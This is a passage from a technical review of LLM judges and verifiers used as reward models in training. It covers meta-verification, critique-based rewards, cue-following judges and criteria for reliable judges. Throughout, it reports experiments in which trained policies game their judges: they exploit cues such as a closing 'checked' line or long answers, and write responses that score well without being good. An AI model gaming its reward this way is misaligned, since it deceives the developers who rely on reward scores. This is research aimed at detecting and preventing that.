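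Kong and colleagues also used their scale to test existing models on 888 proofs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but its average score on them was only 55.1%, so its correct rejections earned about 0.75 on average. This average doesn't show how many of the rejections were lucky. GPT-5.5 may have found the fatal error nearly every time and missed smaller ones, or it may equally have been perfect in half its rejections and missed the fatal error in the other half.

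### Checking critiques against human key points

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use a bonus to train judges that compare two responses. They had 60,000 labelled comparisons, of which 12,000 came with human critiques. From these critiques, they trained a system called MetaCritic to list the key points that a good critique of a particular pair should cover. It then labels each point as matched, missing or misstated in the judge's critique. If m points match, u are missing and e are misstated, the score for the reasons is

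q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

Suppose MetaCritic lists four key points. A critique that states two correctly, leaves out one and gets one wrong has a score q of 4/7, or 0.57. A correct verdict earns 1 + λq, where λ sets the size of the bonus, and a wrong verdict earns 0 whatever its reasons. Li and colleagues withhold the bonus from wrong verdicts because rewarding their reasons could separate the reasons from the verdict and invite exploitation.

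MetaCritic penalizes a misstated key point more than a missing one, but it does not penalize an invented fault that concerns none of the key points. DeepSeek's meta-verifier has the opposite gap, because it checks for invented faults but not for omissions.

The method also handles groups in which every verdict is wrong, which give GRPO no learning signal. The judge gets back one of its failed critiques, along with the key points and their labels but not the correct verdict. If the revised verdict is right, the revised critique replaces the original in the group.

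Li and colleagues compared average accuracy on seven benchmarks, including their own versions of the two earlier methods:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Verdict reward | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Product (Binghai Wang and colleagues) | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| Bonus (Zongqi Wang and colleagues) | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

EnGRICH did best, but the two earlier methods hardly differed from the plain verdict reward, although their inventors had reported clear gains. The test was unfair to the product method, which could use only the 12,000 comparisons with human critiques. The bonus method used all 60,000 and still gained nothing on the larger model. Li and colleagues may also have tuned the rival methods less carefully than their own.

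Removing the bonus for key points but keeping the guided revisions lowered the larger judge's average to 68.2%. The bonus therefore accounts for about two of the three points by which EnGRICH beat the verdict reward. Without the bonus, 25.8% of correct verdicts came with critiques that matched the human ones poorly, compared with 17.1% for the full method.

### Learning from written feedback

Hong and colleagues train judges without scoring their judgments. In their method, called position-selective self-distillation, the judge first writes a judgment. A second copy of the same model is also given the annotator's one- or two-sentence explanation of the preference. At every position in the judgment, this copy computes the probability of each possible next token, and training moves the judge's probabilities towards the copy's.

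This method doesn't reward verdicts, so the judge gains nothing from a lucky one. It corrects the judge wherever the explanation would have changed what the judge wrote. These corrections are concentrated where the judge chooses its criteria. In a sample of 102 judgments, words naming a criterion made up 0.4% of the tokens but accounted for 11.1% of the total difference between the two copies.

The explanation can make the second copy's predictions more or less certain than the judge's. When an annotator wrote that a response "correctly includes" something, the copy put 97% of its probability on "Correctness" as the next criterion, where the judge's prediction had been uncertain. In another case, the judge put 83% on "Originality", but the annotator's explanation stressed verifiable facts, and the copy spread its probability over alternatives such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity". Hong and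 colleagues suspect that the first kind of correction teaches the judge to memorise particular words, while the second teaches it what the annotator cared about. They therefore train only on the 30% of positions where the explanation increased uncertainty most or reduced it least.

They compared this with a verdict reward on a judge with 30 billion parameters:

| Test | Verdict reward | Self-distillation |
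|---|---|---|
| Chat (RM-Bench) | 74.1% | 80.5% |
| Factuality (RewardBench 2) | 71.8% | 79.2% |
| Focus (RewardBench 2) | 80.0% | 85.7% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 87.4% | 84.2% |
| Safety (RewardBench 2) | 92.4% | 88.4% |

Written feedback helped most where the judge has to decide what matters. The verdict reward was better for mathematics, where the criterion is obvious but hard to apply. But these figures measure only verdicts, and a judge that has learned to name factual accuracy as its criterion may still not check the facts.

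### The regress objection

A model that checks reasons is also a judge, and its training can reward luck too. DeepSeek's researchers trained their meta-verifier to match experts' quality ratings, with no reward for explaining those ratings correctly. If the experts' ratings averaged 0.85, a meta-verifier that approved every analysis would receive an average reward of 0.85 without checking for any faults. A third model could check the meta-verifier, but that model's training could have the same problem.

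EnGRICH has a version of this problem. On the 48,000 comparisons without human critiques, training rewards MetaCritic for key points on which critiques with the correct verdict score higher. "B has a clear heading" could be such a key point, because critiques that choose B are more likely to mention its heading. The standard for good reasons would then depend on a shortcut cue.

The usual reply, which *DeepSeekMath-V2* also gives, is that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one. A verifier looking for errors has to consider every line of a proof, while a meta-verifier given the report "line three divides by zero" has to look only at line three and whatever it depends on. If the task gets easier at each level, a few levels may be enough to reach one where people can check the results with little effort.

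*C2-Faith* (2026) partly supports this. It tested judges on verified chains of reasoning after either replacing one step with an invalid one or deleting some steps. Judges were much worse at locating an invalid step than at detecting that there was one. A verifier that reports a fault has already located it, so the meta-verifier doesn't have to do the harder task. But the judges also overrated the completeness of reasoning with missing steps, which suggests that models are poor at noticing what an analysis leaves out.

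Kong and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to compare verifiers' analyses with experts' notes, and it agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time, though it rejected only 38.7% of invalid proofs when it acted as the verifier itself. But the notes already stated where the errors were, and they instructed the model not to assess the proof again. When Zongqi Wang and colleagues had models assess critiques without a human critique for comparison, GPT-5 mini did no better than chance. Checking reasons is clearly easier with an expert's answer at hand, but the reply depends on a stronger claim.

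*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested several levels of criticism on people and on models. The 32 participants answered exam questions directly at the first level, after seeing two earlier answers at the second, and after also seeing two critiques of those answers at the third. In mathematics, their accuracy rose from 66% to 83% and then 91%.

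People at the later levels had more work to draw on, so the researchers also compared the third level with a majority vote among direct answers that took about the same total effort. In mathematics, the vote reached 82% and the third level reached 91%. On civil service questions, the vote reached 84% and the third level 86%, a difference of one or two questions out of 64.

The models did much worse. When both earlier answers were wrong, Qwen2.5-14B found the right answer in only 1 to 2% of cases at every level. Gemma 2's rate fell from 13.6% with answers alone to 2.7% after two further levels of critique. When only one earlier answer was right, Qwen's accuracy stayed between 52% and 56%. Both models are small and old, and they had to answer the question again instead of checking one stated fault. Still, they seem mostly to have followed what they read, and more levels of critique didn't change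 that.

The reply is therefore fairly convincing for faults that a verifier reports, but weak for those it misses. It also depends on the checker not sharing the verifier's mistakes. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) lists shared biases, cost and sensitivity to prompt wording among the open problems of such systems. DeepSeek's final verifier also performs the meta-verification, so if it misreads line three once, it may well misread it again when it checks its own report.

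### Labels from the verifier's own votes

As DeepSeek's proof-writing model improved, its errors became harder for people to find and label. The researchers therefore had the verifier label new proofs in three steps:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the model writes m meta-verifications. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
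3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label. If no reported fault survives, the label is 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or out of the dataset.

This procedure replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training. *DeepSeekMath-V2* reports that the procedure's labels agreed well with experts' judgments but gives no figure.

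Repetition works well for errors the verifier catches occasionally. If a single analysis has a 5% chance of finding an error, at least one of 64 analyses will find it 96% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, all 64 will miss it 94% of the time, and the flawed proof will get the label 1. The next round of training rewards the verifier for accepting such proofs. For these errors the verifier is like Temp, whose thermometer is always right because a hidden helper adjusts the room to match it.

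Rahman and colleagues measured how much voting improves labels. They had a model check every step of a solution 16 times and labelled each step by majority vote. On 788 steps that the researchers also labelled themselves, the majority vote matched their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check. If the model's mistakes were independent, the majority vote of 16 checks, each 76% accurate, would be correct 98 to 99% of the time. The researchers may have mislabelled some steps, but the size of the shortfall suggests that the model repeats many of its mistakes.

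Reward models trained on the votes were still slightly better at finding errors in solutions (67.5 F1) than those trained on labels from a checking model given the correct final answer (66.4). Rahman and colleagues explain that a checker given the answer marks flawed steps as correct when the solution reaches it, so lucky correctness carries over into the step labels.

Votes are much riskier when the reward is computed from them during training. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded a solver for agreeing with the majority of its own 16 answers, training went well at first but collapsed after 150 steps because the solver had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Labels that stay fixed during training prevent this. DeepSeek's labels are fixed within a round but come from the latest verifier, so shared mistakes can still build up from one round to the next.

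### Better reasons or a better basis

All these methods train on the text of a judgment, which may not reflect what produced the verdict. A judge that picks B because of its heading but writes that A is too long earns the full reward under every formula in the first table. Training could teach the judge to write that sentence without making it rely any less on the heading.

The main result of *DeepSeekMath-V2* fits this worry. The rated quality of the verifier's analyses rose while the accuracy of its scores didn't change, as would happen if it had learned only to write better analyses. The basis for its scores may also have improved in ways that the held-out proofs didn't reveal. The gains in accuracy from EnGRICH are better evidence that the basis changed, since better wording after the verdict couldn't make more verdicts correct. But on RM-Bench, where style often favours the worse response,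 EnGRICH beat the verdict reward by only 1.3 and 2.1 points, compared with about 3 points on average over all seven benchmarks.

Tapwal and colleagues define a property that researchers could measure directly. They call a judge cue-invariant if

P(verdict | texts, cue) = P(verdict | texts),

so that changing an irrelevant cue, such as a label naming the author, doesn't change how likely each verdict is. They require the same of the explanation's average properties. Researchers could train two copies of a judge, one with a reward for reasons and one without, and compare how often each changes its verdict when only the cue changes. If both change equally often, the reward has improved the reasons without making the verdict less dependent on that cue.

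Misleading labels had much less effect on Tapwal and colleagues' judges when the judges had to score from notes they had already written. Rewarding reasons is therefore more likely to improve the basis of a judge's verdict if the judge has to derive the verdict from those reasons.

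## What a lucky judge does to the model it trains

A policy model receives only a reward for each answer, not the judge's reasons, so a correct reward has the same effect whether the judge checked the answer, guessed or followed a cue. Developers might therefore ignore how a judge reaches its verdicts as long as the verdicts are usually right. Several large training experiments are relevant here, and their results seem to conflict at first.

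### Evidence that cheap judges train good policies

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial tasks. Each task came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A verifier decided which criteria an answer met, and the weighted total became the reward. The researchers screened 52 models as verifiers and chose 12 for training. They measured how well each agreed with three expensive reference judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, which also graded the trained Qwen3 models.

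Verifiers that agreed better with the reference judges did not reliably produce better policies. On the medical tasks, the largest policy scored 0.46 after training with xAI's Grok 4.20 and 0.37 after training with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, although gpt-oss-20b agreed better with the reference judges. It scored 0.45 after training with Google's Gemma 4 26B. Averaged over all three subjects, policies trained with Gemma 4 26B scored within one point out of 100 of those trained with the best verifier tried. Grading 1,000 tasks costs about $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6.

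Some verifiers left policies worse than before training. LFM2 24B agreed poorly with the references (an F1 score of 0.54), and the smallest policy trained with it ended well below its untrained score. On the harder medical tasks, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 26B both had F1 scores of about 0.76 as verifiers, but the policies trained with Qwen3 8B fell below the untrained model, while those trained with Gemma were among the best. Unless this was chance, the two verifiers must have made different mistakes, or their mistakes must have changed differently during training. The study doesn't show which, because it measured agreement on a fixed set of answers and included no dedicated test for biases that a policy could exploit. It also didn't repeat the runs with different random seeds.

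*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* seems to be evidence against having judges reason before they give a verdict. It compared judges that wrote a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. Judges that gave the verdict first, so the critique couldn't have informed it, trained the best policy in 12 of 16 settings, counting ties. These included all eight settings with the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, and four of eight with gpt-oss-20b. The researchers suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then follow it to the wrong verdict.

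Giving the verdict first also produced the most accurate verdicts in five of eight settings, so this result isn't a case of worse judges training better policies. A better example from the study is that when gpt-oss-20b scored each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of answering true or false, its accuracy fell in all four settings, but the policies did better in seven of eight comparisons. Finer scores produced fewer ties, which left GRPO with fewer groups that provided no training signal. Most of the gains were small, though, and the policies in these comparisons had fewer than 2 billion parameters. Language models also supplied both the labels for measuring accuracy and the final grades.

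### Errors that spread to new questions

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, examined what a policy carries over from its judge to questions outside the training set. In 814 training runs, they trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5.

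The model learned to exploit isolated grading errors only on the questions where they occurred. One artificial grader accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a formula with no pattern the model could learn. After training, this grader accepted 83 to 85% of the model's wrong answers to training questions, so the model had memorised many of the wrong answers that were rewarded. On new questions, the grader accepted 35 to 36% of the model's wrong answers, the rate expected by chance.

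An error about a whole kind of question spread much further. Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama-3.1-8B answered 12 of them correctly, but a strict judge rejected 11 of those correct answers. On new questions, the trained model answered "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had known, including Rome for the Roman Empire. It still named 99% of the present-day capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused to name, so it hadn't forgotten most of them.

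To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance took the same judge's verdicts at a more lenient setting and changed only those on the 12 answers. The model refused to answer 5% of the questions about capitals of former states when all 12 answers were accepted, and 90% when all 12 were rejected. In both cases it said "I don't know" to only 6 to 8% of ordinary test questions, so the overall rate did not reveal the problem. A majority vote of five judges still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12, because the judges rejected many of the same answers.

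The judge usually had the relevant knowledge. It put the probability that "Rome" was the right capital for the Roman Republic at 0.96, but at the strict setting it accepted only answers above 0.98. Yue and Vance found that the judges also doubted capitals of little-known present-day places, so the rejections seem to have depended partly on how familiar the place was. When such a judge rejects a wrong answer about an obscure state, the verdict is correct and raises its test score. But the verdict may be lucky, and the same tendency also leads it to reject right answers.

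The researchers compared errors by dividing each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions:

| Grader's error | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers chosen without a pattern | 0.01 |
| Accepts wrong answers that the other judges reject | 0.09 |
| Rejects right answers because the judge is strict | 0.17 to 0.27 |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 0.67 |
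| Rejects most right answers to certain kinds of question | 0.77 to 0.87 |

The judge's errors carried over to the model it trained when they depended on something visible in the question or the answer. A preference for long answers is one example, since a model can make any answer longer. These results come from short factual questions, and Yue and Vance did not establish whether errors carry over in the same way when models write longer, open-ended answers.

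### Policies that also score well with stronger judges

Having a stronger judge grade a policy can fail to reveal the bad influence of the judge that trained it, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard, first to label the training data for smaller judges and later to grade the policies those judges had trained.

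The smaller judges did well on ordinary tests. A non-reasoning judge that compared two responses agreed with the gold-standard judge 90.0% of the time, and a reasoning judge agreed 94.8% of the time. But policies trained with the non-reasoning judges learned to exploit them, so the policies' scores from the training judge approached the maximum while their scores from the gold-standard judge eventually fell. This happened with judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, although larger judges delayed it. Rubrics written by the gold-standard judge raised one judge's agreement score from 87.8 to 89.7 out of 100 but didn't prevent the failure.

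Policies trained with the best reasoning judges kept getting higher scores from the gold-standard judge, especially after 700 to 1,000 training steps. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the policies had learned to write responses that scored highly without being good answers. These responses also scored well on a public benchmark that used a different judge. Changing the gold-standard judge's instructions to counter the problem did not work.

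This result weakens the reassuring evidence on cheap verifiers, because that evidence also depends on grades from stronger language models. Plesner and colleagues averaged the grades of three reference judges from different companies, which makes it less likely that one judge's quirks explain the scores. But the judges could share weaknesses, as those in the jury did. The training runs with cheap verifiers also lasted only about 100 steps, which may have been too few for the policies to discover such responses.

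### Random and systematic errors

Separating random errors from systematic ones makes the two sets of results easier to reconcile. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong. The probability of a systematic error also depends on some other feature, such as a keyword or the type of question. A policy can learn to produce or avoid such a feature, but it has no similar way to influence random errors.

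Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied random errors in programming. They rewarded a policy for the share r of unit tests that its program passed. With probability p, they reversed the test results for a whole group of attempts at the same problem. The expected reward is then

p + (1 − 2p)r.

As with random errors in a judge's training labels, writing a working program is still rewarded on average as long as p is below one half. Without errors, the policy's average test score late in training was 0.890. Reversing up to 20% of the groups lowered the score by less than one point out of 100, though the 95% interval at 20% includes a loss of almost three points. Reversing 30% lowered it by two points, and reversing 40% lowered it substantially.

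Random errors on individual attempts did more harm than errors that affected whole groups. At an error rate of 10%, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864 with individual errors and to 0.891 with group errors. The researchers drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the policy couldn't memorise them, and they state that these experiments don't model persistent blind spots.

Yue and Vance compared the two kinds of error at the same level of strictness. Two judges that accepted as many answers as the answer key led Llama to refuse 42% and 38% of the former-state capitals it knew. A grader that randomly rejected just as many right answers led it to refuse only 4 to 5%. More random errors did more harm. When models trained with random rejections said "I don't know" as often as those trained with the strictest judges, Llama refused half of these capitals.

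### Two judges with 90% accuracy

A judge with random errors and one with systematic errors can look equally good on a test but train very different policies. Suppose two judges decide whether solutions to math problems are correct. The guessing judge correctly judges a randomly chosen 80% of solutions and tosses a coin for the rest. The cue judge accepts any solution that ends with a statement that the author has checked the result, and it judges all other solutions correctly.

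The judges are tested on solutions by the untrained policy, of which 40% are correct, 50% are wrong and lack the announcement, and 10% are wrong but have it. The guessing judge errs on half of its coin tosses, or 10% of all solutions. The cue judge errs on the 10% that are wrong but have the announcement. Both judges are therefore 90% accurate. The guessing judge's verdict is lucky when its coin toss happens to be right, and the cue judge's is lucky when it accepts a correct solution because of its last line.

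In training, they give these average rewards:

| Solution | Guessing judge | Cue judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 1 |
| Wrong, without the announcement | 0.1 | 0 |
| Wrong, with the announcement | 0.1 | 1 |

The guessing judge often gives a single solution the wrong reward, but training combines many verdicts. After 100 verdicts on each kind of solution, its average reward will usually be within about 0.03 of 0.9 for correct solutions and of 0.1 for wrong ones. More verdicts make these averages more precise, whereas more verdicts from the cue judge only make it clearer that the announcement earns the full reward.

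Suppose half of the problems are easy for the policy and half are hard. Suppose also that each update multiplies the share of each kind of solution by a factor that depends only on its average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. With the guessing judge, the share of correct solutions grows relative to both kinds of wrong solution at every update. With enough training, almost all solutions become correct, even on the hard problems, while the judge remains 90% accurate.

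With the cue judge, correct solutions and wrong solutions with the announcement earn the same reward, so the ratio between them never changes. Together they replace all the other solutions:

| Problems | Correct before | Wrong with announcement before | Correct after | Wrong with announcement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 78% | 10% | 89% | 11% |
| Hard half | 2% | 10% | 17% | 83% |
| All | 40% | 10% | 53% | 47% |

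The cue judge's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 53%, although the judge hasn't changed. It now accepts every solution, so the average reward in training is a perfect 1, compared with about 0.9 for the guessing judge. A developer who looked only at the rewards would prefer the cue judge.

A real policy could do worse than this, because it applies what it learns on one problem to others. It can reuse the same announcement on every problem but has to work out each correct solution separately. It could do better if it rarely wrote the announcement before training. If only 0.1% of the untrained policy's solutions to the hard problems were wrong and included the announcement, training would raise that share to about 5% instead of 83%.

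### How training changes the cases a judge meets

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tracked this process in arithmetic experiments, using a program that knew the right answers. By about step 50, the verifier that accepted numbers close to the correct one was accepting nearly all of the policy's wrong answers. Almost every attempt then earned the full reward, so the policy had little to learn from, and its true performance plateaued below the level it reached with a perfect verifier.

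Training doesn't amplify every systematic error. The researchers also trained policies with verifiers that accepted any answer containing a particular three-token phrase. As with the single words described earlier, the outcome depended on the phrase's initial frequency and on how well it went along with correct answers, which they measured by its conditional advantage,

C(t) = the average of A*(y) over all outputs y that contain the cue t,

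where A* is the advantage that a perfect verifier would have given. C(t) is positive if outputs with the cue tend to be better than average. Common cues with a negative C(t) led to collapse, while common cues with a positive C(t) usually let the policy improve for a while and then stop. Rare cues with a negative C(t) tended to disappear, because the policy abandoned them as it learned to answer correctly. Rare cues with a positive C(t) could spread along with the right answers.

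A judge that relies on a shortcut cue such as length will often have a positive conditional advantage at first, so a policy trained by it may improve early on and then learn to produce the cue without the quality. The early improvement makes the problem harder to notice.

Some studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed found similar changes with more realistic judges. In one, as a policy trained with a weak medical judge, the share of criteria the judge newly credited that the policy hadn't met rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a stronger judge. In another study, a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. That study didn't train the models against the verifier, but a policy's wrong answers can likewise become harder to catch as it improves.

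Policies don't always learn to exploit a judge's errors. When researchers planted eight biases in judges, policies learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. In a programming experiment, unit tests that accepted some faulty programs inflated the reward by about eight points without changing accuracy on new problems. These false acceptances did not become more common over 800 steps, apparently because the policy had no simple way to write faulty programs that the tests would miss.

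### What the experiments leave open

None of these experiments directly compares a grounded judge with a lucky one of equal accuracy. The pair of verifiers with the same F1 score comes closest, but nobody established what their verdicts were based on. A direct test would match two judges for accuracy on the untrained policy's answers, use minimal pairs to find out what each responds to, and then train a policy with each. It would also need to grade the policies with something other than a language model, such as unit tests that neither judge had seen.

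It is also unclear how much a better judge helps. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) compared 12 combinations of judge and policy. Policies exploited judges less severely when the judges were better at telling right answers from wrong ones (correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Exploitation may also have started later with better judges, but this is uncertain (correlation 0.51, interval −0.18 to 0.92).

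Gupta and Joshi report that 44 of the 46 training studies in their review used a Qwen model, and that few trained a policy with more than 32 billion parameters. More capable policies may produce and exploit cues that these small ones never did, so results from small policies could understate the risk of training a large one with a lucky judge.

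## Criteria for a reliable judge

A developer choosing a judge has to infer from tests how it reaches its verdicts. Each of the five criteria below rules out some judges that are right by luck and would pass other criteria. A "floor" is a minimum score that the developer sets before testing.

| Criterion | Measurement | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in each class | Share of correct answers accepted, and share of flawed answers rejected | Both clearly above 50%, the rate for a coin toss |
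| Minimal pairs | Share of pairs with both verdicts right, minus the share with both wrong | Above the floor for every kind of error tested |
| Stability | Share of items that keep one verdict across repeats, swapped orders and rewordings | At least 95%, and changed verdicts count as errors |
| Accuracy during training | Both class rates, and the share of acceptances that are correct, on new answers from the policy model | Above the floor at every checkpoint |
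| Reasons | Share of verdicts whose reasons are all true, and which change when someone removes or refutes those reasons | Above the floor |

Researchers already test judges for class accuracy, performance on minimal pairs and stability. A few studies have tracked a judge's accuracy during training, but making this a condition for using the judge is an inference from the arguments about changing cases. The criterion for reasons is also an inference, and it combines checks that different teams have run separately. The pass rules are inferences too, and the right minimum for passing depends on what the judge is for.

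### Accuracy in each class

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on chatbot responses, 8.3% of which break a content rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the acceptable responses, while Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. Judge B has the higher plain accuracy, at 90% to Judge A's 85%, but a judge that never reported a violation would score 91.7%.

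Collot and colleagues recommend Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing. For a verifier it is

J = share of correct answers accepted + share of flawed answers rejected − 1.

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for any judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, including one that always gives the same verdict. J also measures how well a judge preserves differences between models. Judge A has a J of 0.61, so if two models' true violation rates differ by 10 points, the rates it reports will differ by about 6. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, selecting by balanced accuracy, which ranks judges exactly as J does, found the best judge 75% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy.

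But a single number may not show which mistakes a judge makes. Gupta and Joshi report that one general verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A specialised reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The tests used different answers, so the comparison is rough, but J is 0.50 for the general verifier and 0.59 for the reward model. If 30% of the answers in a batch are correct, about 52% of the answers the general verifier accepts will be correct, compared with 93% for the reward model. Developers should therefore set separate minimum accuracies for correct and wrong answers, with the higher minimum for the class where mistakes do more harm.

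For judges that compare two responses, the classes are "A is better" and "B is better". Plain accuracy works well there, because testers can easily balance the labels.

A judge can meet this criterion merely by following a cue. If the cue matches correctness in 85% of cases in each class, a judge that relies on it has a J of 0.70, which is higher than that of any judge just described.

### Both members of a minimal pair

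Suppose the cue is a confident closing line, which appears in 85% of naturally occurring correct answers and is missing from 85% of flawed ones. A judge that accepts every answer with this line and rejects the rest is right 85% of the time. The tester then pairs each answer with an edited copy, adding an error if the answer was correct or repairing the error if it was flawed, and leaves the closing line unchanged. The judge gives both answers in a pair the same verdict, but only one of them is correct. Its accuracy therefore falls to 50%, and it never judges both answers in a pair correctly.

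Another judge really checks one case in five, with 95% accuracy, and follows the cue in the rest. On natural cases it scores

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 85% = 87%,

which is barely better than the cue alone. If it checks both members of one pair in five, and its errors on them are independent, it gets 0.2 × 0.95² = 18% of pairs wholly right. The table adds a judge that tosses a coin and one that checks everything:

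| Judge | Natural cases | Members of pairs | Both right | Both wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Follows the cue | 85% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Checks one in five | 87% | 59% | 18% | 0% | 18 points |
| Checks everything | 95% | 95% | 90% | 0% | 90 points |

The share of wholly right pairs can mislead on its own, because the coin toss gets more pairs wholly right than the judge that sometimes checks. Subtracting the share of wholly wrong pairs removes the effect of guessing. The result equals Youden's J for the members of the pairs. J is the sum of the accuracy rates on the two classes, minus 1, which is the average over pairs if a wholly right pair scores 1, a pair with exactly one right verdict scores 0, and a wholly wrong pair scores −1.

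The small judge in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* got 37.7% of pairs wholly right, twice as many as the judge that checks one in five. But it also got 17.8% wholly wrong, which leaves a difference of about 20 points. By this measure, the two judges are about equally good at telling pair members apart.

Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, propose a different correction. They compare the number of pairs a model gets wholly right with the number it would probably get if its correct answers fell at random among all the items. A model with 65% accuracy that gets 45 of 100 pairs wholly right does at least as well as 93% of such random arrangements. A model with 75% accuracy that gets 55 pairs wholly right does at least as well as only 37%. This shows whether a model's correct answers tend to come in whole pairs. However, at a fixed accuracy, every extra pair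 wholly right comes with another wholly wrong, so a higher score doesn't mean a verifier is better at telling sound answers from flawed ones.

Testers also need to check that the edited answers are a fair test. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) compared people's scores on original and edited test items. On film reviews, their accuracy was 94.3% before editing and 93.9% after, and the largest drop across four datasets was 6.8 points. If people do much worse on the edited items, a judge's failures on them may be due to flawed edits.

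Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, inserted errors into reference solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They chose each error to match a particular deduction under the marking scheme, which produced 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions. Two annotators graded these from 0 to 7, agreeing exactly on 58% and to within one point on 85%. Graders evidently disagree about small deductions, so pairs for testing a verifier should contain errors that clearly make the proof invalid.

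Minimal pairs test only the errors that someone thought to insert, which is why the pass rule applies to each kind of error separately.

### Stability

A correct verdict could easily have been wrong if it changes when the judge is asked again or the order of the responses is swapped. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives no credit when a swap reverses the verdict, but it does give credit when the judge picks the right response in one order and declares a tie in the other.

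Judges seem to be more consistent when they reason before giving a verdict. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, found that a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters kept its verdict after the order of the two answers was swapped in 83% of cases without explicit reasoning and in 91% with it. On the hardest chat comparisons, the rates were 73% and 80%.

Researchers testing the effect of rewording have to separate it from ordinary randomness. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items under two instructions with the same meaning but different wording. It compared each judge's agreement across the wordings with its agreement with itself on identical prompts. This is a sensible control, but it can make a noisy judge look reliable. When one judge ran inside an agent system, the estimated effect of rewording shrank because the judge's agreement with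 itself fell even more than its agreement across wordings. Testers should therefore report both rates.

Tests of a judge should also combine changes to the answer order and the judging criteria. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) crossed two answer orders with three versions of the criteria, so each judge assessed every item under six conditions. A judge might remain reliable when the answers are swapped or the rubric is made stricter, but not when both changes are made together.

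Judges should be tested separately on changes of layout. The four judges in *Judge Reliability Harness* did worst on these changes in most of the benchmarks, even though the changes only added or removed blank lines, spaces and indentation. The judges did better on paraphrases.

A judge can be stable and still judge badly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small judges rated each response three times. Llama-3-8B gave the same rating every time for 97% of responses, and Qwen2.5-7B for 92%. But on mathematics, Llama's ratings barely correlated with human ratings (0.03), while Qwen's correlated moderately (0.51). Averaging many verdicts doesn't solve this problem, because a preference for the first response remains in the average (*The Coin Flip Judge?*, 2026). The judge that follows the closing line would also pass every stability test that doesn't change that line.

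### Accuracy on the policy's own answers

A judge that supplies rewards has to stay accurate as the policy's answers change. At regular checkpoints, the developer should take a random sample of new answers, get labels that don't depend on the judge, and recalculate the rates.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) checked a judge against an answer key for a whole training run. The judge, which never saw the correct answers, rewarded a small model for its solutions to mathematics problems. A program compared all 25,600 solutions with the answer key and recorded the results without affecting the reward. Throughout the run, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's true accuracy. If the model had been learning to exploit the judge, the reward should have risen above the true accuracy.

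They also trained a policy on 1,758 problems that the untrained model mostly failed. When a reward above 0.5 counted as acceptance, the judge accepted 65% of correct answers and 9 to 10% of wrong ones. Both class rates are much better than guessing, and the share of wrong answers accepted didn't rise during training. But only 17% of the answers were correct, so these rates imply that about four in ten accepted answers were wrong. This is why the criteria in the table include the share of accepted answers that are correct as well as the class rates.

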